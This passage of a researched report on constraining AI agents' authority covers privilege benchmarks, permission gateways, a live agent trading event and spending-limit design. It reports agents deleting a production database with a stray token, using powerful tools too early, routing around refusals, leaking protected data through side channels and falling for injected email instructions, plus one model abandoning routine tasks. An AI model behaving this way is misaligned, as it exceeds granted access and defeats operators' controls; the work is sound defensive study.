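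An incident collection can mislead even when its publisher has nothing to sell. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" as a result of the deletion. A researcher who graded severity from that summary would overstate the loss compared with Railway's and Crane's later accounts.

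Incident counts also lack a denominator. Ten deletions in a month could come from a thousand agent tasks or from a hundred million, and the count may rise only because more people use agents or because journalists have become more interested. Companies can keep their accidents quiet. Cases where a narrow token blocked a bad request rarely make the news, so an operator can't learn from a list of disasters how often limits work.

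### ToolPrivBench

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers see every trial, including the uneventful ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, the 544 scenarios with ordinary and needlessly powerful tools that Parkinson and colleagues later used to test privilege labels. To make sure agents never needed a powerful tool, Yang and colleagues had two language models judge whether each tool could do the job alone. Human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which an ordinary tool couldn't do the job or the difference in privilege was unclear.

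The agent has up to five turns, and the main measure is the share of scenarios in which it calls a powerful tool before it has tried every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models tested exceeded 30%. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 64.9% and 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, with Claude lowest at 2.6%.

Temporary errors in the ordinary tools accounted for much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues confirmed the pattern by running two Qwen models with and without the errors. The models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without errors, and in 70.4% and 87.7% with them. A temporary error is no evidence that a task needs more authority, and the sensible response is usually to try again.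 Agents can also respond to a permission system's refusal by looking for another route.

The scenarios cover five kinds of excess. The last three columns of the table give the share of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool too early.

| Kind of excess | Scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using administrator rights for an ordinary job | 139 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 83.5% |
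| Skipping a validation or approval step | 116 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 87.1% |
| Reading or exposing more data than necessary | 99 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 54.5% |
| Affecting more users or systems than intended | 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| Making a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 91 | 6.6% | 16.5% | 49.5% |

Yang and colleagues found that most models were most likely to take administrator rights or skip a safeguard. Claude and GPT-5.2 rarely skipped safeguards, and their highest rates were for making a temporary change permanent. In the marketplace, the equivalent would be overwriting a listing's normal price to end a weekend sale.

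The main measure makes some models look more careful than they are. It doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if the agent tries each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool in Parkinson and colleagues' runs would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the figures were 18.6% and 62.9%. Trying a more powerful tool after three failures may be reasonable when a task is urgent, but an operator worried about the database cares whether that tool ran at all.

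The percentages also depend on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up, which differed in details such as tool order and how the researchers ran the models. Both studies used simulated tools, so they measured the agents' choices rather than the resulting damage.

### Training an agent to use less power

Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may not make an agent more careful with powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, an existing training method. For Ministral-8B, AgentAlign cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but early use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while early use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the ToolPrivBench tasks are legitimate,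 so a model trained to spot harmful requests has no reason to refuse them.

Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer ordinary tools over powerful ones. The models first learned from worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and treated a temporary error as a reason to retry. They then practised on new simulated tasks, where finishing with ordinary tools scored highest. Using a powerful tool was acceptable after a serious attempt with ordinary ones, but drew the largest penalty without such an attempt. On ToolPrivBench, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers reached 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed between 95.8% and 100.2% of their previous levels.

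This is a large improvement, but even the best of the trained models still used a powerful tool too early in nearly one scenario in five. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gain may be smaller on real tools. An operator who rents a model from its developer often can't retrain it this way, but can label the tools. Parkinson and colleagues found that labels helped Qwen3.5-397B most, whose rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. When they replaced 30% of the labels' cost figures with random numbers, two smaller Qwen models kept most of the benefit. With labels, DeepSeek used powerful tools early less often but used them more often overall, in 71.3% of scenarios instead of 62.9%.

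### Harmless permissions that combine

An operator can check every permission separately and still give an agent too much authority. The PocketOS agent could read files, which a coding agent has to do, and send web requests, which it might need for downloading a library. Together, these permissions gave it control over the production database, because one of the files contained a token and Railway accepted requests from anyone who held it. Moving the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented this without removing either permission.

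Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the marketplace adds a review agent that can approve refunds but can't make payments itself. The support agent may refund up to $200 on its own, or up to $5,000 with the review agent's approval. The review agent bases its decision on case notes written by the support agent. This resembles a company rule that one employee requests a payment and another approves it.

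Suppose a buyer writes that he is returning a $450 sofa. The support agent misreads this and records the sofa as returned. The review agent approves the refund based on that record, and the support agent pays the buyer $450 while he still has the sofa. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The approval gave no protection because the only evidence for it came from the agent issuing the refund.

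Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this pattern decision manipulation and gives a way to search for it. One agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective authority is then

> E(U) = A(U) together with A(V) for every agent V that U can influence, directly or through others

where A is the set of actions that an agent's own permissions allow. Here the support agent's effective authority includes both approving a large refund and paying it. To separate them, the operator can have the review agent check the delivery company's records, which the support agent can't edit, and ignore the notes.

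Almost any two agents in a busy company share a file somewhere, so Parisel counts an influence only when it spans a large enough distance between the resources involved:

> distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth, in the company's organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, two highly sensitive resources in the same finance office are about 0.014 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are about 0.219 apart. He sets the threshold at 0.219. With that threshold, the method would miss the sofa refund if the marketplace kept its support and review agents' resources in a single office. A lower threshold would catch it but flag more harmless links. Parisel presents a theory without measurements, so it is unclear how many false alarms an operator would have to sort through.

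### Would better models need fewer limits?

One objection to narrow permissions is that they make up for poor judgement, so they will be needed less as models improve. An agent that reliably picks the weakest sufficient tool could hold a powerful credential as safely as a trusted engineer does. The ToolPrivBench results give this some support, since the rates range from 64.9% for the worst model to 2.6% for the best.

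Parkinson and colleagues, however, found more premature use of powerful tools in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (63.4%) than in the 8-billion one (56.6%), so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate also comes from giving up. In the follow-up, it usually tried each ordinary tool once, met three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem. It completed only 19.9% of the scenarios and used a powerful tool in 7.9% of all scenarios, so about two in five of its completed tasks involved one. Stopping may be right when the next step is to delete a database, but with a $60 refund it leaves the buyer waiting because of an error that a second attempt would have cleared. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege raised completion to 32.0% and cut the use of powerful tools to 2.0%.

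Low average rates are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Yang and colleagues recorded no premature use by Claude in the 76 business scenarios, but with so few scenarios, a model with a true rate of almost 4% could get the same result by chance. Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, and answered that he was already using Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. That model wasn't one of the eleven in ToolPrivBench, but it belongs to the same generation as the one that scored best.

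Operators may also give better models more work. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per task but gets twenty times as many tasks, the number of mistakes doubles. The value of the extra tasks may still leave the operator better off, but the total loss from excess authority has grown.

The objection is stronger against some limits than others. The marketplace's $200 refund ceiling blocks some legitimate refunds, so evidence that a new model makes fewer mistakes is a good reason to raise it. The power to delete databases was never useful for managing PocketOS's web addresses, and a better model would not have changed that. The company would have lost nothing by removing that power from the token, provided Railway offered a way to do it.

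## Why limits are enforced outside the model

If the marketplace's $200 refund ceiling stands only in the agent's instructions, it is a soft limit. To make it a hard limit, the operator needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that checks each tool call and can refuse it. The argument for using one has three premises:

1. A model follows its instructions only with some probability.
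2. Some losses are permanent.
3. A model can't talk a check round if the check doesn't read the model's prose.

If all three hold, limits on actions that can cause permanent losses belong in an enforcement point.

### How well the premises hold

Instructions affect what agents do, but less than the agents' final answers suggest. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. Agents made a forbidden change in 8.1% of trials without data-handling rules in the prompt and in 5.5% with six rules. The rules had a much larger effect on what the agents wrote, cutting the share of final answers that contained a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. Most of the tasks called for a policy to intervene, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower.

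A low rate still matters when an agent makes many calls. If p is the chance that one call breaks a soft limit, then

> chance of at least one breach in n calls = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 0.1% chance of breaking the limit, an agent that makes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. This figure assumes that calls are independent. An attacker who finds a sentence that works can send it again, so real breaches may come in clusters.

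Some of an agent's actions are harder to undo than others. Fireblocks, which holds digital assets for businesses and signs their transactions, warns customers that blockchain transfers authorised by an agent are irreversible. A card refund is less final, because the operator can ask the buyer to return the money, and anyone can correct a badly written product description. A soft limit may be enough for product descriptions, and it saves the operator from building and maintaining a check.

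A hard limit is immune to persuasion but not to false information. Code that compares 450 with 200 gives the same result however moving the buyer's story is, but some of the facts it relies on may come from the model or an attacker. Rule 2 of the marketplace policy requires the buyer to have reported a problem, and buyers can lie on the form. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) have the model declare a purpose with each call, such as paying a bill, but acknowledge that this does not prove good behaviour. A tricked model can declare a permitted purpose. The operator should therefore base hard limits on records that neither the agent nor the customer can edit.

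Soft limits remain useful alongside hard ones. If an agent's instructions include the $200 ceiling, it can tell the owner of a broken sofa that an employee has to review the refund, without first attempting a refund that will fail. Instructions can also cover things that are hard to code, such as how patient to be with a regular customer.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the marketplace enforces its limits through a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the payment company. The agent requests a $60 refund for the broken lamp.

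1. **Identity.** The gateway learns which agent is calling from the platform that runs the agent, not from anything in the call. Otherwise, as Millstone and colleagues point out, an agent could escape its own restrictions by claiming to be a different one.
2. **Policy lookup.** The gateway finds Rule 2, which covers refunds. If it found no rule, or couldn't load the policy, it would refuse the call.
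3. **Argument checks.** The order matches the conversation, the buyer has reported a problem, and nobody has refunded the order before. The buyer paid $60. Refunds in the last 24 hours stand at $1,400, so this one would bring them to $1,460.
4. **Decision.** The gateway can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person. Here it allows the call.
5. **Execution.** The gateway counts the $60 against the limits, attaches the payment key and sends the request.
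6. **Log.** The gateway records the agent, the call, the rule, the decision and the payment company's reply.

AgentCap, a system built by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, issues a signed token, or capability, when its policy engine approves a call. The token is a modern form of Hardy's ticket. It specifies the agent, action, resource, session and declared purpose, along with an expiry time and a number of uses. A separate gateway checks the signature and the limits before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. Issuing a token and verifying it each took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds.

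AgentCap also writes the log entry in the same branch of code that makes the decision. If a separate part of the program wrote the log, a programmer could forget to call it, or the entry could record the wrong reason for the decision.

Designers disagree about whether to tell an agent why its call was blocked. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) returns the reason and suggests that the agent try other tools or arguments. Millstone and colleagues tell the agent only that the call failed. The marketplace would do better to explain, since an agent that doesn't know why a refund failed can't tell the buyer what to do next. Explanations make the limits easier to probe, but that matters less when the rules cap totals, as Rule 2 does.

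### Where the check can sit

An operator can place a check at several points between the model and the money. Each covers different actions, and each has gaps.

| Place | What it can cover | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Every tool the software runs, including built-in ones | Code or an intruder that can alter the software |
| A gateway | Every call that passes through it, checked against the operator's records | Built-in tools, and direct calls with a credential found elsewhere |
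| The target service | Every request to that service, by any route | Requests that the credential allows but the task doesn't need |
| A bank, signing service or smart contract | Every transfer from the account | Payments within the limits that nobody should have made |

Shi and colleagues offer their system, Progent, as a library or a proxy, and the two forms show the trade-off between the first two places. The library goes into the agent's code and can cover built-in tools, but it depends on the software around it staying intact, which is a risk if the agent can run programs on the same machine. The proxy needs no changes to the code but misses any built-in tool that doesn't use its connection.

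A gateway that filters data also needs a description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. Somebody has to write and maintain descriptions for the rest.

A direct call with a stray credential, as in the PocketOS deletion, bypasses both the agent's software and the gateway, so only the target service can refuse it. A check at the service or the bank is therefore harder to bypass, but it is based on less information because the payment company can't see the conversation.

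Fireblocks enforces all spending limits at the point where it signs payments. Its payment agent has no cap in its code and never holds the private keys. The customer sets a maximum per transaction, a maximum per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients and an amount above which a person must approve the payment. According to the company, these rules hold even if an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent. It also advises customers to keep little money in each agent's account, because an agent can't spend more than the balance even if a rule is badly written.

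For the marketplace, it makes sense for the gateway to check orders and reasons, and for the payment company to also apply the $2,000 daily cap if it supports daily caps. A mistake in the gateway would then cost at most a day's refunds.

### Who writes the rules, and what they cover

An enforcement point needs rules, and writing them for every possible request is slow, so Progent uses a language model to write them. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes a new policy that lets the agent read recent emails, look up the Slack account and post there.

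A model that reads emails can fall for instructions hidden in them, so Progent doesn't let the model widen the policy alone. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then

> the change is a narrowing if A(new) is contained in A(old), and an expansion otherwise

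Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions and sends changes that expand them for approval. In the example, adding the tools for the summary expands the permissions, while restricting Slack posts to the user's own account, once the agent has learned the account's name, narrows them. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the model proposes permission to do that, the solver classifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

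Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It was 2.5% with the initial policy frozen and 0% with careful human review. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider.

People write AgentCap's rules. For each tool, the rules specify its permitted purposes, the calls that must come first and the permissions that an agent may not hold together. They also mark arguments that need a trusted origin, such as the name of the person to be paid. The name has a trusted origin if the user gave it when asking for the payment. If it appears only in a document that the agent read, AgentCap refuses the payment.

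*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) focuses on rules that depend on earlier calls. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. Agenra's enforcement software records where each value came from and what the agent has already done. It allows the message only if the text came from the tool that removes private fields, the address came from the company directory and the agent hasn't tried to send the message before. A failed attempt counts because the message may have gone out before the error. Checking each call separately couldn't enforce the one-attempt limit, since the second message may be identical to the first.

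Millstone and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the person who builds an agent often doesn't own the data it uses. In their system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, the data's owner sets a ceiling and the agent's own policy can only narrow it:

> allowed calls = calls the owner allows ∩ calls the agent's policy allows

The symbol ∩ means a call has to be in both sets. If the marketplace's finance department sets a $200 ceiling, the support team can give its agent a limit of $100 but not $300. The system also removes records, fields or parts of a text from a tool's output before the output reaches the model.

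### Attack success and task completion

A system that refused every call would stop every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the share of tasks completed is also known. The table shows both measures with and without each system.

| System | Test | Harmful outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 73.6% → 59.6%, in a rerun by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
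| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |
| Agenra | Sending a report, Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 → 5 of 20 |
| Agenra | Sending a report, Hermes | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 → 10 of 20 |
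| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Office tasks, four models | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

InjecAgent is another public set of attacks. All rows except the last show results under attack. In the last row, an outcome is harmful if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In that row, the agents without the system still had the six written rules.

Every system cut harmful outcomes, but the effect on completed work varied. Under attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by almost nothing on AgentDojo and by 8 to 12 percentage points on InjecAgent. Without an attack, it reduced completion by 3 to 12 points. These results come from single runs, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had the test's task descriptions when they wrote the AgentDojo policies. An operator who doesn't know what customers will ask for would probably block more legitimate work.

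Studies disagree about how much Progent reduces task completion. Shi and colleagues report that it kept completion close to that of an unprotected agent. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran the test, completion fell by 14 points, which they attribute to Progent's generated rules often allowing only the argument values that the model had expected. That is a plausible fault in rules written before the work starts, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao developed a competing system.

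Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement reports the largest drop in completed tasks. Part of the drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to deny or hold the request in 12 of the 71 tasks, but the scoring still counted those requests as work to complete. The share of trials that finished permitted work without exposing anything rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Agents completed 90% of the trials for the five tasks that should have passed through unchanged, but five tasks are too few to show how often the system would obstruct ordinary work.

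In the Agenra trials, agents under attack failed most of the tasks they otherwise completed, with or without a guard. The guard kept the private report from going out, but usually the public version didn't go out either. A simpler guard, handwritten for this one task, did equally well, so Agenra's advantage would have to come from being easier to reuse and check when the rules change.

### DX Terminal Pro

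These results all come from test environments. But *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, an event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days. The researchers work for DX Research Group, which ran the system. The trades are on a public blockchain, but many of the other figures come from the company's own logs.

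Each user put ether, a cryptocurrency, into a vault and gave the agent a strategy. The agents bought and sold 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. Users could change the strategy, pause the agent or withdraw uninvested funds, but they couldn't choose individual trades. They deposited more than 5,000 ether in total, and the agents traded about $20 million. All the agents used the same model, a version of Qwen3, which the software queried 7.5 million times. Each time, the model had to return a single call to buy, sell or observe. About 300,000 of these queries led to an action on the blockchain.

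The vault was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them only under its own rules. The agent's role let it swap one currency for another, but not withdraw money, change the settings or strategy, transfer ownership or call other contracts. A tricked agent could therefore make bad trades but couldn't send the vault's funds to a thief.

Other hard limits applied to each trade. Software outside the model checked the user's balance and the list of permitted tokens. It also enforced a cap on trade size and a maximum slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trade gets. Users could set the cap from 5% to 100% and the maximum slippage from 0.10% to 50%. At the highest settings, the hard limits would stop very little.

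Users also had five sliders for preferences such as trade size and how often to trade. These were soft limits, because the software turned them into text for the model. They worked reasonably well in the live event, where agents on the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade and those on the highest spent about 95%.

Reaching that point took 24 revisions of the prompt. In an early version, agents treated loose guidance figures as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less often (8.3% of the time) than those on the middle one (10.7%). Agents cited rules they had made up in 57% of sell decisions, until new wording cut this to 3%. Moving the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned it from 3% to 74%. Testing can evidently improve a soft limit. But unlike the cap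 on trade size, which didn't depend on the prompt, a soft limit may work differently after somebody edits another paragraph.

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully, but this figure excludes calls that were malformed or that the policy checks rejected. If the checks rejected 1,000 of 2,000 proposed trades and 999 of the rest settled, the success rate would be 99.9%, although only about half the proposals had gone through. The figure is good evidence that the software built and submitted valid transactions correctly, but it doesn't measure how often the model proposed something forbidden or whether the trades were any good.

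The paper's main claim is that reliability came from the system around the model and not from the model alone. The prompt experiments support this, since the model stayed the same while its behaviour changed. The evidence for the hard limits is weaker because nobody ran the same market without them, so it's unclear how much money they saved.

### What an enforcement point misses

An enforcement point allows any action that the policy permits, including foolish ones. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Every trade that settled had passed its own vault's checks, but none of those checks covered the other vaults' activity. Interrupting the rush would have required a limit on the whole market or a person able to halt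 its orders.

In testing before the event, agents also rushed to sell a token called DOGPANTS when its price crashed, placing 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The crash was part of the game's design, and holders were due compensation, so keeping the token could have paid better. The developers fixed this by explaining the compensation more clearly to the model. A lower cap on trade size would have made each mistaken sale smaller without correcting the agents' misunderstanding.

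Users' results were modest even though the controls worked. The share of profitable vaults was highest, at 41%, among the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat.

An enforcement point also applies its policy when the policy is wrong. The first Agenra policy for the report didn't require the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls that agents had made in their trials, that policy let through five messages whose text came from somewhere else. The hand-written guard had refused all five, and Agenra did too once the researchers added the missing rule.

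A policy can also be too strict. AgentCap's policy checker found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission and a second rule forbade holding both at once. AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. A refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One refusal therefore lowers the starting score to 0.56. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 to send money, so an agent refused once for an honest mistake would need 79 normal results in a row before it could send money again.

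Information can escape by routes that the checks don't cover. In four trials with Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, agents gave out a protected email address they had never seen by combining a person's name with the company's usual address format. In another, the system hid the email field from the results but still let the agent search it, and the agent searched for fragments such as "@partner" and "singh" and reported how many records matched.

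### Who may change the policy

A limit is unreliable if the agent can change the rule that sets it. If the marketplace agent can edit the policy file, an attacker who wants a $5,000 refund can first have the agent raise the limit from $200 to $5,000. The agent therefore must not have write access to the policy, and the credentials for changing it should be stored where the agent can't reach them.

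People should need more approval to widen a limit than to tighten it, because widening exposes more money on every later call, and the person doing it may be mistaken, hurried, dishonest or deceived. If a second person must approve the change, one error or stolen password isn't enough to widen the limit. Fireblocks advises customers to require two approvers for any policy change, so that nobody can widen an agent's spending authority unnoticed, but it gives no figures on how many mistakes this catches.

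Requiring two people for every change delays urgent restrictions. If false refund claims start arriving at two in the morning, the employee on duty should be able to cut the refund ceiling from $200 to $20 without waking a colleague. Late refunds are usually easier to correct than fraudulent ones, but somebody should review the lower ceiling the next day because it will also delay refunds to honest buyers.

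This arrangement needs a reliable way to tell whether a change widens or narrows a rule. Suppose an employee replaces "up to $60 on any order" with "up to $100 on orders over a month old". The new rule covers fewer orders, but it allows an $80 refund that the old rule would have blocked, so the change needs a second approver. Progent's solver makes this kind of comparison, and an operator could use the same method for standing rules.

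The second approver also has to consider what the change will do to the agent's work, because widening a permission can break a task. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two items, A and B, once each. Its software searches the permissions in order and uses the first that fits:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
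|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B, once | A, once | Works | Refused |
| After widening | A or B, once | A, once | Fails at B | Works |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer finish its task, but it can do something the operator meant to prevent.

Agenra includes a checker for such changes. On 51 policy revisions that the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke one. Because no existing task would fail, it would also approve raising the limit on Alice's report from one message to two, which would let the agent send the report twice. Whoever approves a wider limit therefore needs to know which new actions it would allow, as well as which tasks would stop working. For instance, before raising the refund ceiling to $500, the marketplace could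 run last month's refund requests through the old and new rules and have the second approver read the ones that only the new rules would allow.

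## How spending limits work

The gateway can refuse a refund that would take the marketplace past $2,000 in 24 hours only if it tracks how much the agent has already refunded. A running total works when refunds arrive one at a time and each one clearly succeeds or fails. It can be wrong when two refunds arrive together or the payment company's reply goes missing. The operator also has to decide what to count, because each kind of limit still leaves some way to lose money.

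### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Loss that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | The size of one payment | Many small payments, such as 50 refunds of $200 |
| Cap per period | The total paid in an hour, day or week | A loss that recurs, such as $2,000 a day for a month |
| Lifetime budget | The total the agent can ever spend, or spend on one task | A fast loss, since the whole budget can go in the first hour |
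| List of allowed payees | Who can receive money | Overpayment to somebody on the list |
| Prefunded balance | The money in the agent's account | Misuse of the money already there, and debts the agent runs up elsewhere |

Rule 2 of the marketplace policy combines several of these limits. It caps the total refunded on an order and the total refunded in any 24 hours, and it pays only the card that bought the goods. The card restriction acts as a payee list with one entry. It stops the agent from sending money to a stranger, but it doesn't stop a refund to a buyer who lies about a broken lamp, because that buyer is the allowed payee.

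A lifetime budget suits a job with an end, such as buying furniture for a new office. It works poorly for customer support, because the agent would eventually use up the budget and stop refunding honest buyers.

Fireblocks recommends a small prefunded balance as a backstop against badly written rules. This works only if the account has no overdraft, and automatic top-ups can also undo the protection. If the account refills with $2,000 whenever it falls below $200, the balance no longer limits total spending. A small balance also doesn't stop an agent from ordering goods on credit and owing more than the account has ever held.

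Payee lists need a rule for what an empty list means. *AESP*, a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, treats an empty list as permission to pay anyone (Wang, 2026). An operator who deleted the last payee to stop all payments would instead remove the restriction on payees. To reduce this risk, *AESP* requires the owner to confirm with a fingerprint or face scan before the list can become empty. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, an empty list would block payments to everyone.

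None of the five limits covers losses through bad prices, since an agent that sells a $60 lamp for $1 hasn't paid anybody.

A budget is a hard limit only if some system enforces it. The agent running a shop called Andon Market had $100,000 to spend, but it isn't clear from that figure alone whether the money was a card limit, an account balance or a number in the agent's instructions. The bank would refuse a purchase that exceeded a card limit or a fixed balance. A number in the instructions is a soft limit, so the most the agent could lose would depend on what its cards and accounts allowed. An operator can check its own setup by having a test agent attempt a purchase one dollar over the budget.

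### Two refunds at once

Suppose the marketplace agent has refunded $1,900 in the last 24 hours. Two buyers complain at the same moment, and two copies of the agent each request an $80 refund.

| | Simple check | Check with a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First request | $1,900 + $80 = $1,980, so the gateway allows it | $1,900 + $80 = $1,980, so the gateway allows it and sets $80 aside |
| Second request, before the first has paid | The recorded total is still $1,900, so the gateway allows it | $1,980 + $80 = $2,060, so the gateway refuses it |
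| Total refunded | $2,060 | $1,980 |

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition. An overshoot of $60 is small, but it grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If k requests all read the same old total and no payment can exceed c, then

> largest possible total = limit + (k − 1) × c

With $1,800 already refunded, 20 simultaneous requests for $200 would each pass the simple check, and the total would reach $5,800.

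A reservation is an amount that software sets aside from a budget before an action runs. The gateway allows a payment only if

> spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit

The system that enforces the spending limit must check the total and reserve the money in a single step. If it checked first and reserved a moment later, a second request could read the old total in between.

AESP enforces spending limits in an isolated program that holds both the spending policy and the keys for signing payments. The program takes the payee and amount from the payment it is about to sign, not from the agent's description of it. It then runs eight checks, the last of which compares the payment with the remaining budget. If the payment fits, the program reserves the amount before it handles any other request. When it returns the signed payment, it counts the reserved amount as spent. It cancels the reservation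 only if signing fails.

The strict rule about release matters because a signed blockchain payment, like a signed cheque, can be submitted later. Suppose the agent obtained a signature for $80 and reported that the payment had failed. If the gateway returned the $80 to the budget, the agent could get a second payment signed and submit both. A card refund calls for similar caution. The gateway should keep the $80 reserved unless the payment company confirms that it hasn't paid.

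Reservations can block legitimate payments. If the first $80 refund in the example later fails, the gateway will have refused the second buyer's refund even though the limit had room for it. If the gateway crashes after making a reservation, the money may also stay set aside indefinitely. The operator needs a routine that compares old reservations with the payment company's records and releases those that never led to a payment.

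AESP also keeps a separate total for each currency and doesn't convert between them. An agent with a limit of 500 in each of two dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can therefore spend about $1,000. It can't get around its limits by switching to a currency without a stated limit, because such a payment doesn't pass.

Wang describes a test with 1,500 simulated requests but has not yet reported results. The case for the design therefore relies on reasoning about how the program behaves and assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the signing keys.

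### Limits that reset

If the marketplace's $2,000 daily limit reset at midnight, an agent deceived by fraudulent buyers could issue ten $200 refunds at 11:58 p.m. and ten more at 12:01 a.m. The marketplace would lose $4,000 in three minutes, although neither day's total exceeded the limit.

A rolling window prevents this by adding up the payments made in the 24 hours before each request. At 12:01 a.m. the earlier refunds still count, so the gateway refuses the next one. The agent can issue refunds again at 11:58 p.m. that day, when the first batch is 24 hours old. The gateway has to store the time of each refund, which is a little more work than setting a counter to zero every night.

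The rolling window can make honest buyers wait longer than a midnight reset would. If genuine complaints use up the limit at nine in the morning, refunds can resume after 15 hours with a midnight reset, but only after 24 with the rolling window. An employee can issue urgent refunds in the meantime, or the operator can raise the limit if this happens often.

A rolling daily limit doesn't spread spending through the day. Wang acknowledges that an agent can spend everything left in its daily budget within seconds. The marketplace could add a limit of $400 an hour, which would give staff time to notice a fraud before it had cost the full $2,000, but it would also delay some legitimate refunds after a bad delivery day.

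Longer windows limit losses that continue for days. AESP's sample policy allows 100 units of a currency per payment, 500 in any 24 hours, 2,000 in any seven days and 5,000 in a calendar month. An agent that spent 500 a day would reach the weekly limit on the fourth day, whereas the daily limit alone would let it spend 3,500 in a week. The monthly limit resets on the first of the month, but this matters less because the rolling limits still apply across that date.

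### Retries and duplicate payments

Software that doesn't receive a reply usually resends its request. If the gateway sends the payment company a request for a $20 refund and the connection drops, the gateway can't determine whether the request or the reply was lost. Resending the request may refund the buyer twice, but without a second request the buyer may get no refund.

A unique request number, often called an idempotency key, removes the dilemma. The exchange works like this:

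1. The gateway creates a number for the refund and stores it with the order and amount.
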